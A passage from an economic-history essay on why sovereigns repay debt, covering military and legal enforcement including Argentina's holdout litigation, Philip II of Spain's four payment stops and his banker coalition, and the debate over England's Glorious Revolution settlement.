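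Armed force is the most direct sanction, and historians disagree about how often creditors could rely on it. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier call gunboat diplomacy an effective and common way of enforcing debts before 1913. They estimate that bond prices in the American sphere of influence rose by an average of 74 percent after Theodore Roosevelt announced in 1904 that the United States would police its neighbours, and then did so.

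Tomz replies that governments seldom used or even threatened force on behalf of bondholders. When European warships blockaded Venezuela in 1902, the dispute was over injuries to foreigners and their property, not the unpaid bonds. He also found that investors lent to countries they had no hope of coercing, and that debtors paid militarily strong creditors no more reliably than weak ones. If fear of force had been the main reason to pay, debtors should have paid weak creditors less reliably. The price rise after 1904 suggests that investors valued an enforcer when one appeared, but most lending went ahead without one.

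A default may also damage a state's other relationships. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe argued that a government that breaks its word to lenders may look unreliable to allies, treaty partners and foreign firms. A state can use bank deposits in place of loans but not in place of allies, so this argument can hold even if Bulow and Rogoff are right about credit. It assumes, however, that allies see a default as evidence of how the government will treat them, and few researchers have tested whether they do.

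The last reply is that default harms the country's own economy. Suppose a state owes 60 to foreigners and 40 to its own banks, and cannot default on one group without the other. Default saves the country 60, since the other 40 only moves from the banks to the treasury. But if the banks then cut their lending and that costs the economy 70, the state does better to pay everyone. Consistent with this, private credit falls after a default, and falls further where banks hold more government bonds. Countries whose banks hold more of these bonds also default less often. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The economics and law of sovereign debt and default*, reviewed the research and found more support for domestic costs like these than for either foreign sanctions or exclusion from credit.

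But governments can sometimes separate the two groups. Before its default in 2001, Argentina moved many of its own residents into new securities, which it later treated better than the bonds that foreigners still held. Aitor Erce and Javier Díaz-Cassou examined ten recent defaults and judged that four governments favoured domestic creditors, three treated both groups alike and three favoured foreigners. Foreign lenders are therefore safest when the government can't easily tell their bonds apart from those held by people it dares not ruin.

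### What courts can now reach

The exception to sovereign immunity for commercial dealings became American law in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 and British law two years later. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state that issues bonds is acting commercially, so its bondholders can sue it. American and British rules matter to many other countries because in 2009 New York law governed two thirds of emerging-market government bonds by value, and English law governed more than a quarter.

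A creditor who wins in court still has to collect. American law generally protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless the state uses it for business in the United States, and it gives special protection to central bank reserves and military equipment. Argentina's creditors had one of its naval ships detained in Ghana in October 2012, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release that December.

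NML Capital, a fund owned by the American investment firm Elliott Management, found a better method. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of more than 90% of its bonds eventually exchanged them for new ones worth much less. NML refused and demanded payment in full. Its old bonds contained a *pari passu* clause, a promise to rank them equally with Argentina's other foreign debts. In 2012 a federal judge in New York ruled that Argentina was breaking this promise by paying the new bonds but not the old ones. He ordered Argentina to pay NML in full whenever it paid the new bondholders, and barred the banks that passed on its payments from helping it violate the order.

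The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014. Argentina sent the next payment for the new bonds to its trustee bank, which could not pass it on, and in July it defaulted again. Early in 2016 a new government agreed to pay NML and three other funds about $4.65 billion, and in April it sold $16.5 billion of bonds.

The judge could punish the banks, and Argentina could not pay its other foreign creditors without them, so he did not need to seize anything in Buenos Aires. In Kletzer and Wright's model, outsiders shun a defaulter because it is in their interest, but here a court ordered them to. Argentina still did not give in. It accepted a second default and held out for nearly two more years, until voters had replaced its government and the new one wanted to borrow abroad.

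Panizza and colleagues described several prominent cases that seemed to revive the legal system as a way to enforce sovereign debts. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, later tracked creditor lawsuits over four decades. They found that these suits had become more common, and that those in American and British courts disrupted the debtor's access to foreign credit.

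Borrowers and lenders have responded by rewriting their contracts. Before Argentina's default in 2001, about 95 percent of government bonds issued in New York required every holder to agree before the payment terms could change, so a single fund could refuse and sue. In the decade after the default, 21 percent did. Most of the rest let a large majority, often three quarters, impose a settlement on everyone. These clauses make it harder for one fund to hold out, though a fund that buys enough of a single bond issue may still block the vote.

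In June 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier to sue foreign states. In *CC/Devas v. Antrix*, a dispute over a cancelled satellite contract with a company owned by the Indian state, it held that the 1976 Act does not require a plaintiff to show that the defendant had substantial contacts with the United States. The ruling did not add to the list of assets that a winning creditor may seize. Courts therefore have most power over a government that keeps commercial property within their reach, or that needs banks in New York or London to handle its payments.

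## How did Philip II of Spain keep borrowing after four defaults?

Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, answered to no court. Castile, which paid for most of his campaigns, had only six months of peace during his reign. War makes a king's promises to lenders less reliable, and Philip stopped paying his bankers four times. Yet his debts reached about 60 percent of GDP, and Drelichman and Voth find that he could borrow again within a year or two of each default.

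### Two kinds of debt

Most of the debt consisted of juros, long-term bonds that paid 5 to 7 percent a year out of a particular tax. Castile's main cities collected many of these taxes themselves. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley explain in *Debt policy under constraints* that each city first deducted the interest it owed to juro holders and then sent the king the rest. The interest money therefore never passed through his hands, and the men who ran the tax belonged to the same social circles as the bondholders. Philip never defaulted on the juros as a whole.

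But Philip could not issue as many juros as he liked. He could fund them only from taxes classed as "ordinary", and the Cortes, the assembly of the Castilian cities, controlled which taxes those were.

Philip met urgent needs with asientos, short-term contracts with bankers. The banker delivered money, often to an army in Flanders or Italy, and the king promised to repay him in Castile, on average within about two years. Philip needed these loans partly because his income was uneven. He took a fifth of all silver arriving from the Americas, which supplied 40 percent of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. In an average year, in 1566 prices, he received 6.6 million ducats, owed 34.9 million and signed new asientos for 2.5 million. He defaulted on the asientos, which made up only 12 percent of his debt on average but a third in 1575.

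| Payment stop | Debts affected | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1557 | Asientos with the Fugger and Welser families of Germany, mostly inherited from his father, Charles V | Incomplete |
| 1560 | Asientos with the same German families | The Fuggers received crown assets, including the mercury mines at Almadén |
| 1575 | 14.6 million ducats of asientos, mostly with bankers from Genoa | 1577, with an average loss to lenders of 38 percent |
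| 1596 | 7 million ducats of asientos | 1597, with a loss of 20 percent |

Some historians count three defaults. Conklin reports in *The Theory of Sovereign Debt and Spain under Philip II* (1996) that the talks of 1560 continued the bankruptcy of 1557.

### From the stop of 1575 to the settlement of 1577

The third default was the largest, and it left the most evidence about what each side could do to the other.

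1. On 1 September 1575 Philip suspended interest and principal on the asientos. He also stopped paying interest on juros that the bankers held as security.
2. The Genoese stopped lending. They also stopped moving money to Flanders, where his army was fighting the Dutch revolt. Other bankers refused to lend too, but German and Spanish firms carried 2.1 million ducats to Flanders over the next two years.
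3. In March 1576 the governor of the Spanish Netherlands died, and Dutch nobles seized control of his council. Soldiers who were owed back pay mutinied, and in November they sacked Antwerp.
4. The king's officials tried to split the bankers by offering better terms on old debts in return for new loans. Two leading Genoese, Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo, negotiated at length in 1576 but made no deal. The Fuggers' agent in Spain proposed a loan to pay the troops, and the family stopped him.
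5. By March 1577 the two sides had agreed that the king owed 15.2 million ducats, and they had a draft settlement. Philip did not sign it until 5 December.
6. The bankers gave up between 30 and 58 percent of their claims, depending on the loan. They took the rest in juros, which new taxes would pay for, and a group of ten lent him another 5 million ducats.

### How the bankers held together

Drelichman and Voth read 438 lending contracts from 1566 to 1600 in the royal archive at Simancas to find out why the lenders stuck together. Sixty-three families lent to Philip, but ten supplied more than 70 percent of the money. Nearly a third of the contracts had several lenders, and the partnerships overlapped. The Spinola family lent alongside sixteen others. These links joined 27 families, most of them Genoese, who together provided 72 percent of the funds. Loans from a single family were slightly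 larger on average, so the partnerships were not simply a way to pool money for loans too big for one family.

Financial and family ties among Philip's bankers gave them ways to punish one another. In 1569 Lucián Centurión and Agustín Spinola lent the king 80,000 ducats, and six other Genoese bankers were to make half the repayment on his behalf. If the Spinola had made a private deal with the king that left out those six, the six could have kept money worth half the loan. Bankers also used one another's bonds as security, and many of their families intermarried.

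They also protected one another. When a banker in Milan failed to return 300,000 ducats that Philip had deposited with him, Grimaldo offered to lend the king the same sum if he dropped the case.

Drelichman and Voth found no outsider who lent during a payment stop, so we know only what outsiders expected to happen if they did. In September 1576 Hans Fugger wrote to his brother Marx about a loan their agent had proposed, warning that the Spaniards "will suck us dry and exploit our position" and that if the family ever refused a demand, the king would stop paying them too. Drelichman and Voth read this as the reasoning in Kletzer and Wright's model, in which outsiders do not lend to a cheat because he will cheat them too. Since only the Genoese could meet Philip's needs, he would eventually have to settle with them, and he could then default on whoever had helped him in the meantime.

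The letter supports only part of this. Hans feared that the king would cheat him, but the quoted passage does not give a deal with the Genoese as the reason. Anyone might hesitate to lend to a king who had just stopped paying. There is some evidence that the Genoese and their allies punished outsiders themselves. Conklin cites the historian Richard Ehrenberg, who found that the Fuggers' transfers to Flanders turned the king's other creditors against them, and that these creditors did what they could to harm the Fuggers at court.

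Carlos Morales (2013), in *Endeudamiento dinástico y crisis financieras en tiempo de los Austrias*, doubts that the bankers were so united. He objects that Drelichman and Voth ignore the division between "old" and "new" Genoese families and the events in Genoa in 1575. Some bankers were certainly tempted to settle separately. In the stop of 1596, Ambrosio Spinola sought a special deal for himself while negotiating for the other bankers. But he got the same terms as everyone else, and no banker obtained a separate settlement in either stop.

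### What the lenders earned

Asientos promised their lenders 20.3 percent a year on average, when juros paid about 7. Much of this return lay hidden in exchange fees and other favours, because the Church disapproved of interest. In *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (2011), Drelichman and Voth subtract two kinds of loss from it. The king rescheduled about a tenth of the lending in ordinary dealings with individual bankers, and if they earned no interest on that tenth, it cost them 2.0 percentage points. The stops of 1575 and 1596 affected about 21 percent of the lending and wiped out 32 percent of the affected sum, which cost another 6.7 points. That leaves

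20.3 − 2.0 − 6.7 = 11.6 percent.

On these figures, the bankers would have earned more by buying juros only if the two stops had wiped out more than about 53 percent of the affected loans. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it counts the whole loss against a single year although the average loan lasted nearly two. Carlos Morales objects to adding up the contracts at all, since bankers often lent less than they had agreed to and the same money could appear in several contracts. Drelichman and Voth removed duplicates, but that does not correct for money that was never lent. Carlos Morales still accepts that the lending was profitable.

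### Silver fleets and excusable defaults

The high price of an asiento often included a form of insurance. Of the 435 contracts studied in *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, 285 allowed the repayments to change, for example if the silver fleet was late or a tax brought in too little. In a 1566 contract, the bankers Centurión and Spinola agreed to deliver 95,000 ducats in Flanders in two instalments, and the king agreed to pay them in August. If the first silver fleet had not arrived by the end of July, he could pay later, adding 1 percent a month. The bankers' annual return would then fall from 24.1 to 15.6 percent.

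Most of these clauses gave the king more time, and he usually paid for it. In 74 contracts he could postpone repayment, by 7.3 months on average. Drelichman and Voth could calculate the clauses' value in 260 cases. If the event a clause covered occurred, the bankers would have gained in 145 of these cases and the king in 66. He seems mainly to have wanted to avoid having to find cash at the worst moment.

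A loan clause can depend on a fleet's arrival because everyone can see it and neither side can fake it, but a contract cannot easily list every way a war might go wrong. In 1988 the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck suggested that lenders may cover such disasters through an unwritten understanding. They called a default "excusable" if it follows a misfortune that both sides can verify and that lenders allowed for when they priced the loan. Lenders do not punish an excusable default, but they would punish a default in a good year.

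Suppose a banker wants to get back 107 on average for every 100 he lends. He expects the king to pay in full four times out of five and to pay 62 percent of the debt otherwise, so he must ask for about 116. He receives 116 in a good year and 72 in a bad one, which averages 107. When a bad year comes, he has no reason to stop lending or raise his rate, because he has already charged for that risk.

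Philip's defaults fit this account fairly well. He defaulted only when his revenue was below trend and his military spending was above trend. In 1574 military spending alone exceeded his revenue by a quarter. Drelichman and Voth found that he paid no more for loans after 1577 than before, after adjusting for their size, length and currency. If the bankers had thought worse of the king because of the default, they should have charged him more.

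Conklin objects that Philip neither defaulted nor rescheduled his debts after he lost the Armada, his invasion fleet, in 1588. This was the worst shock of the reign, so if his lenders had informally insured him against bad years, he should have received relief then. Drelichman and Voth answer that the insurance theory rules out defaults in good years but does not require one in every bad year. That is fair, but Philip was at war so often that he had few good years in which a default could have disproved the theory. He had also chosen some of the spending that ruined him, so his misfortunes were not wholly outside his control. The unchanged price of his loans is therefore better evidence for the theory than the timing of his defaults.

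### Rival explanations

The surviving contracts show that Philip borrowed from largely the same bankers before and after his default of 1575. In the seven years before it, 91 percent of the lending came from bankers who had lent to him recently, and in the seven years after it, 89 percent did. The Genoese share fell only from 67 to 64 percent. This contradicts an older account by the French historian Fernand Braudel, in which Philip ruined one group of bankers after another and found new ones to replace them. Braudel's account may be more accurate for the first defaults, which came before the surviving series of contracts begins. The Welsers, for example, never lent to Philip again.

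Conklin thinks the bankers were rational but needed a stronger penalty than refusing to lend. Bulow and Rogoff argued that a king who can save may not need new loans, and Philip could have saved money for his wars. On Conklin's account, the decisive penalty was the bankers' refusal to move money to Flanders. Philip had silver in Spain but could not easily get it to his army, because France was hostile and English ships were in the Channel. Officials sent 800,000 ducats to a northern port but risked shipping less than half of them. The unpaid troops sacked Antwerp, and Philip resumed negotiations.

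Drelichman and Voth reply that the money did reach Flanders. Including the crown's own shipments, about 1.25 million ducats a year arrived during the stop, up from 1.1 million a year in the four years before. In August 1576 the mutineers were owed 123,000 écus, although Philip had sent 400,000 since May. Spanish troops in Flanders mutinied 32 times in his reign, and Drelichman and Voth blame the disaster of 1576 on the governor's death, which left nobody loyal in charge. Their averages understate the damage, since the amount arriving fell from about 1.6 million ducats in 1575 to 1.3 million in 1576. The Genoese refusal probably hurt Philip, but it did not leave his army without money.

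The timing of the settlement also fits poorly with Conklin's account. Antwerp fell to the mutineers in November 1576, and a draft settlement was ready by the following March, but Philip didn't sign until December. If the loss of Antwerp had forced him to give in, he would hardly have waited that long.

*Extorting tax grants from the Cortes* (Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, 2014) attributes the wait to a dispute over taxes between Philip and the Cortes. By the early 1570s, interest on juros was using up nearly all the ordinary taxes, so Philip could not turn his expensive asientos into cheaper juros unless the Cortes agreed to more taxes. In 1574 he ordered the cities to triple their main tax payment, from about 1.2 million ducats to 3.7 million. They resisted, and three years later the tax was bringing in only about 2 million.

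The stop put pressure on the cities because the Genoese had raised much of their money in Castile. Once the king stopped paying the bankers, they stopped paying their own creditors, and he shielded them from lawsuits. The accountant Sebastián López de Orozco could not recover 1,792 ducats from Grimaldo, yet faced jail over his own debts. Two banks in Seville failed in 1576. The great fairs at Medina del Campo, where merchants settled their accounts, did not meet for more than three years. In July 1577 a letter in Philip's name described his negotiations with the Cortes and the bankers as "much dependent" on each other. That autumn the Cortes agreed to double the tax, completing its votes on 16 November. Philip signed with the bankers less than three weeks later, on the terms drafted in March.

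Because the letter dates from the second year of the stop, it is strong evidence of why the stop lasted so long but weaker evidence of why it began. The cities disliked the bankers and at first cheered the stop, so Philip may have discovered only later how useful it was against the cities. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley believe he foresaw the effect, because he had studied credit markets since his youth.

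Drelichman and Voth noted in an early draft of their work that Philip had used the default to win a tax increase. The tax vote explains when he settled, but not why he paid the bankers once he had the money. Drelichman and Voth can explain the payment by his need for future loans, but the Cortes was also pressing him to settle, and Castile's merchants could not recover their money until the Genoese recovered theirs. The evidence rules out a succession of ruined bankers as the explanation for 1575, but it does not show how much of the 62 percent Philip paid to keep his lenders and how much to revive Castile's credit.

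### What the coalition needed

A boycott like this requires a small enough group of lenders that they can watch and punish one another. Philip took new loans from about nineteen lead bankers in a typical year before the default and about twelve afterwards.

The lenders must also provide something that the king cannot buy elsewhere. Philip found other firms to move his money, so the embargo on transfers did limited harm, but nobody else would lend on the scale he needed at short notice. He could not easily sell juros instead, because the Genoese also dominated their sale, handling 3.6 million of the 6 million ducats' worth that he issued between 1560 and 1565.

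Finally, the king must keep needing the bankers' services. Conklin points out that the Genoese had reason to fear a Spanish victory in Flanders, since in peacetime a refusal to lend would have hurt the king less. Something like this happened after 1577, when the fighting eased, revenue rose and Philip took few new asientos for almost a decade. By then the bankers had exchanged their old claims for juros. Their repayment now depended on the cities that collected the taxes and on Philip's reluctance to default on bonds that wealthy Castilians also held, rather than on his wanting another loan.

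## What did the English settlement after 1688 change?

Castile's stock of long-term bonds grew from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, about as fast as the Crown's revenue. The English Crown sold no such bonds until 1693. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, traces the difference to control over taxes. Buyers of long-term bonds want to know that the borrower can raise new taxes if the old ones fall short. Continental kings had enough power over their assemblies to promise this. English kings needed the consent of Parliament and were often at odds with it, so they had to borrow for short periods or force their subjects to lend.

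This changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when the Dutch leader William of Orange invaded England and his Catholic father-in-law, James II, lost the throne. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, and in 1689 it set out its terms in the Bill of Rights. By 1697 the government's debt had risen from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. Economists often cite the settlement as the standard example of a sovereign making its promises credible. Historians disagree about which parts of it mattered, and some doubt that it changed much.

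### How the Stuarts treated their lenders

The early Stuart kings repaid their forced loans late and changed the terms while the lenders waited. In 1617 James I took a one-year loan at 10 percent. When it came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He paid no interest for several years after that, though each year the lenders "agreed" to another renewal. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority. It had also been slow to repay an earlier loan, and in July 1616 still owed £112,000 of the £116,381 it had borrowed in 1611–12.

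North and Weingast report that by the 1630s the Crown could not borrow in London or abroad. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt. It had also been selling the estates that brought in about half of its revenue in 1603. Each sale covered one year's deficit but made later ones larger.

The quarrel between Charles I and Parliament led to civil war, his execution in 1649 and eleven years without a king. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II found lenders again. But in 1672 he suspended payment on more than £1 million of short-term debt, a default known as the Stop of the Exchequer (the royal treasury). He gave the creditors long-term claims instead, and still owed much of the interest on them when he died. His brother James II had not cleared the arrears by the Revolution of 1688.

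Cox notes that in the Stop, Charles repudiated debts he had taken on alone, but not those that Parliament had authorised. He needed Parliament for future taxes, so defaulting on loans it had backed would probably have harmed him more. Parliament's approval therefore seems to have protected lenders sixteen years before the Revolution, but few loans had that approval.

### North and Weingast's argument

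North and Weingast argue that the settlement made the Crown's promises credible because the king could no longer break them alone. He now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or a tax, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. It could also audit his spending. James I and Charles I had dismissed chief justices who ruled against them, but judges now kept their posts unless they committed a crime or both houses of Parliament removed them. The threat of deposition backed all these limits, since the Crown's opponents had removed two monarchs in forty years.

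New ways of borrowing also protected lenders. With each new long-term loan, Parliament passed a tax to pay the interest, so the king could not decide each year whether to pay. From 1698, a separate fund made up any shortfall in these taxes.

In 1694 the government needed another large loan and invited the subscribers to form a corporation, the Bank of England. They lent £1.2 million at 8 percent. Investors took up a third of the loan on the first day and the rest within about two weeks. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts, and it could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. The historian Macaulay observed that the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once if the government had stopped paying interest to it. A king who defaulted would have ruined the institution he needed for new loans. The Bank's subscribers also acted as a single lender, so they did not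 need the partnerships and marriages that had held Philip II's bankers together.

William had reason to accept these limits, because in exchange Parliament voted him enough taxes to fight a major war against France. The money also eased the shortages that had driven earlier kings to break their word. North and Weingast call the arrangement self-enforcing because the king gained by keeping to it and risked his throne if he did not.

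### Why did Parliament not become the new plunderer?

Parliament could now overrule the king, so it might have seized property itself. North and Weingast think its members faced more obstacles than the Stuarts had, though they were no more high-minded. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to assent. A group that wanted a favour at public expense had to win over all three, and independent courts could still obstruct it.

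Parliament also lacked the means to plunder. In 1641 it had abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that enforced the king's proclamations, and the reformers dismantled the administration through which he had regulated trade. Trying to rebuild these institutions would have alarmed everyone they might later be used against. The Whigs, the party with the most support among merchants, preferred a government that left the courts and business alone.

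Some of these obstacles were temporary. North and Weingast concede that as the Crown weakened in the later eighteenth century, so did the checks on Parliament. They say the system balanced power for "well over sixty years".

Parliament took more from its subjects than the Stuarts had. According to Cox, tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695, and had tripled by 1700. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued that the Revolution initially hurt growth because it raised taxes. But people could foresee these taxes, unlike the seizure of the bullion in the Tower.

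### What happened to the debt

North and Weingast's main evidence is the growth of government borrowing:

| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Government spending (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| 1710 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| 1740 | 47.4 | 6.2 |

Government debt grew from 2 or 3 percent of national income in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697, and by 1720 it was about equal to a year's national income. Interest rates fell over the same period. The government paid 14 percent on a long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 percent in the later 1690s, 5 percent in 1721 and 3 percent in the 1730s. Since the government was borrowing more at lower rates, lenders must have become more willing to lend. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government.

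### How new were the rules?

Few of the rules in the settlement were new. Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, compared each clause of the Bill of Rights with earlier law and found that nine of its fifteen measures were not new and three more only extended existing rules. Parliament's control of taxation went back to about 1400, and neither Charles II nor James II had challenged it. The three new measures barred Catholics from the throne, outlawed a church commission of the kind James had set up, and required Parliament's consent for an army in peacetime. William defied the army rule until Parliament used its control of taxes against him, as it had against Charles II in the 1670s.

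The rule on judges came only with the Act of Settlement of 1701. Murrell counts it as the only clause in either statute that was new, survived intact and was highly relevant to economic promises. But it did not take effect until 1714 and covered only the three highest common-law courts in London. It did not protect the Lord Chancellor, whose court handled a large share of property cases. Until 1761 a judge's appointment could also end when the monarch died. Rulers had already appointed judges on similar terms in fifty-seven of the seventy years before the Act.

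Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, likewise argue that the balance of power changed more than the written rules did. They find precedents for nearly everything on North and Weingast's list. Parliament had provided for oversight of royal spending in 1624, 1644 and 1667. Charles I's execution had already shown that kings could lose their thrones. The declaration of 1689 said only that Parliaments should meet "frequently", although a fourteenth-century statute of Edward III had called for one every year.

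Yet Parliament has met every year since 1689. According to Pincus and Robinson, its sessions became almost twice as long as under the two previous kings and produced more than twice as many statutes. The old rules had not achieved this, so something must have made kings start to follow them.

Murrell doubts that 1688 was a turning point even in practice. He took more than fifty data series, covering most of the years from 1640 to 1760, and estimated when each one's average level or growth rate shifted. If the Revolution had transformed England, many shifts should have come soon after it, but he found no such cluster. This is good evidence against a sudden change in the whole economy. It is weaker evidence about the Crown's credit, because many of the series measure things such as wheat prices, beer production and the number of books published, which a more trustworthy king would hardly have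 changed within a few years.

### A king on short grants

Cox argues that practice changed because Parliament began to vote money for short periods. It had granted James II most of his revenue for life. James had warned Parliament not to "feed and supply him from time to time only" as a way to make him call it more often. After the Revolution Parliament did this, granting William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then for one year, four years and five. The Bill of Rights supported the practice by making it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it.

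Cox measures how much this strengthened Parliament. Let Y be the king's yearly income, T the part that Parliament can end, n the number of years until it can do so, and r the rate at which the king discounts the future. The threat to cut him off, as a share of his income, is then

T / [Y(1 + r)ⁿ].

William's income was about £2.90 million a year. Cox counts £0.69 million of it as permanent, so Parliament could end the other £2.21 million within a year. At a discount rate r of 10 percent, the threat of losing that money is worth 2.21 / (2.90 × 1.1), or about 69 percent of his annual income. For James the figure was 7 percent, because only a few of the duties he collected had time limits, and these ran for five or eight years. At the same discount rate, a loss eight years away counts for less than half as much as one today.

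Part of the gap probably comes from the war with France, since Parliament would have voted war taxes for limited periods anyway. But Parliament also set time limits on the customs, which were ordinary peacetime revenue and which William wanted for life. Because the grants were short, the king would have run out of money if he had not called Parliament, so it met every year without a law that required it.

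They also gave Parliament the leverage to control his borrowing. In 1682 the Commons had resolved to treat anyone who lent to the Crown without Parliament's authority as an enemy. If the king could borrow freely, he could spend the money on policies Parliament disliked, and Parliament would then have to raise taxes to repay the lenders or let them go unpaid. In 1693, when William badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire, he accepted that Parliament must approve any new national debt.

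Parliament enforced this mainly through the lenders. A tax act of 1689, for example, authorised loans of up to £370,000 at no more than 6 percent. Anyone who lent William more would receive no formal order for repayment and would be repaid after the authorised lenders. Parliament authorised loans worth about 5 percent of the Crown's income each year in the last years of Charles II's reign, and 75 percent in the first three years of William and Mary's. The share was still 46 percent in 1699–1700, after the war had ended, so the war alone cannot explain the rise.

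### Punishing the ministers instead

North and Weingast think the threat of deposition helped keep the king to the bargain. Cox thinks it mattered little, because deposing a king is dangerous and far too drastic a response to misspent money. Parliament could also cut off his funds, but doing so while troops were in the field might lose a war, and the king knew this.

Over the following years, Parliament came to punish ministers instead of the king. Under a new convention, the king acted only on advice, and a minister had to answer for each piece of it. If Parliament objected, it could threaten to withhold money until the minister left office. The king could replace a minister much more easily than he could fight a war without taxes, so Parliament seldom had to carry out the threat. The Earl of Sunderland's forced resignation in 1697 ended courtiers' ability to manage politics from the king's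 side without holding a responsible office.

Courts still had no power over the king, but he could do little without ministers, and Parliament could remove them. The New York judge in Argentina's debt case also put pressure on those the sovereign relied on, by threatening the banks that handled its payments. Contemporaries saw how much power this would take from the king. The poet John Dryden complained in 1681 that a king who must always act on advice "can neither do wrong nor right, nor indeed anything".

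The convention took years to develop, and Cox admits that historians do not usually count it as part of the settlement. If he is right, much of what bound the king was not in the documents of 1689, which would explain why Murrell found so little in them.

### Why interest rates are a poor test

The best-known criticism of North and Weingast concerns the price of credit. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution. The rates moved with Dutch rates and were no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a rise in the risk premium on British debt, which is the extra interest lenders charge for the risk of not being repaid. They concluded that markets do not reward institutional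 reform in the short run.

The historian Stephan Epstein, whose argument Cox summarises, gave another reason to doubt the fall in rates. In the early 1690s the English Crown paid 10 percent on short-term loans, while the Dutch paid less than 4 percent on long-term ones and France paid 5. Epstein thought English rates fell after 1700 because England belatedly copied a continental technique, a public debt backed by general state revenue. Cox replies that William knew how such a debt worked when he arrived, but could not set one up until he came to terms with Parliament.

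A deeper problem with the test is that lenders who distrust a sovereign may lend him less, or for a shorter time, instead of just charging him more. Economists call this credit rationing. It can be the better choice for the lender because a higher rate can itself cause a default. If a king will repay at most 110, a lender can safely advance 100 at 10 percent. At 20 percent, the king would owe 120 on the same loan and would default.

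If a reform then raises the most the king will repay to 1,100, lenders can advance 1,000 at the same 10 percent. They trust him with ten times as much, but anyone who looks only at the interest rate will see no change.

Nobody willingly made long-term loans to the Stuarts, so there is no earlier long-term interest rate to compare with the 14 percent of 1693. Cox therefore looks at the amounts borrowed. Long-term debt was zero until 1693, then reached £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. Short-term debt, which Charles II and James II could also raise, grew about fivefold by 1695.

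He accepts that lenders probably also adjust rates somewhat, and finds some sign of this when he separates long-term from short-term loans. On Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, the long-term rate fell from about 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699. Short-term rates fell from 10 percent to between 7 and 9 percent.

The amount a government borrows is not a perfect test either, because it depends on how much the government wants to borrow. William was fighting an expensive war and would have wanted more money than James whatever lenders thought of him. But Charles II also went to war in 1672, and he stopped paying his creditors that year. A lack of demand also doesn't easily explain why there was no long-term debt before 1693, since the Stuarts were short of money for most of the century.

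One part of Sussman and Yafeh's case still holds, because it concerns the amount of debt rather than interest rates. Britain owed less per head than Holland until about 1780, so its credit improved greatly without overtaking that of the leading borrower of the time. If rates are a poor guide to trust, as the rationing argument implies, the fall from 14 percent to 3 is also weaker evidence for North and Weingast's case than they supposed. Pincus and Robinson, who believe that the Revolution was a turning point, call the evidence on interest rates "a red herring".

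High rates may also have reflected doubts about whether the new government would survive, since a lender who trusted William to pay might still charge more in case James came back. Pincus and Robinson count six failed rebellions between 1692 and 1722, and a civil war in 1715. Murrell cites research by John Wells and Douglas Wills, who found that stock market investors reacted when a Stuart return seemed likely.

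### Did private property become safer?

North and Weingast also made the wider claim that private property and private lending became more secure. The evidence for this is weaker. Clark studied the returns that charities earned on land, houses, tithes and private loans from 1540 to 1837. If owners had feared seizure before 1688, they should have demanded higher returns, and returns should have fallen afterwards. Clark found no such fall and concluded that property had been secure since at least 1600.

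Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, uses the accounts of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to track the interest it paid on its borrowing from 1638 to 1683. London rates fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, and by 1680 the Corporation was briefly paying 4 percent, in line with Amsterdam, so the credit market was developing well under the Stuarts. The two cities' rates moved apart after the Revolution and stayed apart until the 1730s.

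Sussman argues that the Corporation could borrow more cheaply than the Crown because lenders trusted it more, so its rates are not evidence that they trusted the Crown. He does not dispute that the Revolution mattered. The Corporation was not a perfectly safe borrower either, since it stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt in 1683. But the findings count against the idea that private credit in England could not develop before 1688. Stephen Quinn's work on a London bank even suggests that private borrowers paid more after the Revolution, perhaps because the government was now competing with them for loans.

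Cox gives up most of the wider claim. He thinks the Stuarts mainly attacked Parliament's rights, and took property where this helped them rule without Parliament. Charities were unlikely targets, so we could learn little from their returns about the assets that kings did threaten. He looks instead at the right to build a road or improve a river and charge for its use. Before the Revolution, an investor could buy such a right from either the king or Parliament, and the king might later sell a competing one.

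Here too the amount invested is a better measure than the return. Suppose the king will respect a project with probability h, and its revenue rises with the square root of the money invested. The best sum to invest is then proportional to h², so it becomes 2.25 times as large if h rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The last pound invested earns less than before, because investors have already taken up the better opportunities.

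Using records collected by the economic historian Dan Bogart, Cox reports that average investment in roads and rivers rose from £5,000 in 1660–88 to £11,600 in 1689–1749. As much was completed in the fifteen years after 1695 as in the eighty-five years before the Revolution. Some of this increase came from easier access to Parliament, which now sat every year and passed 59 percent of bills in 1701–15, compared with fewer than a third under the later Stuarts. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the growth came from safer rights and how much from Parliament meeting more often.

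### Could Parliament prevent a default?

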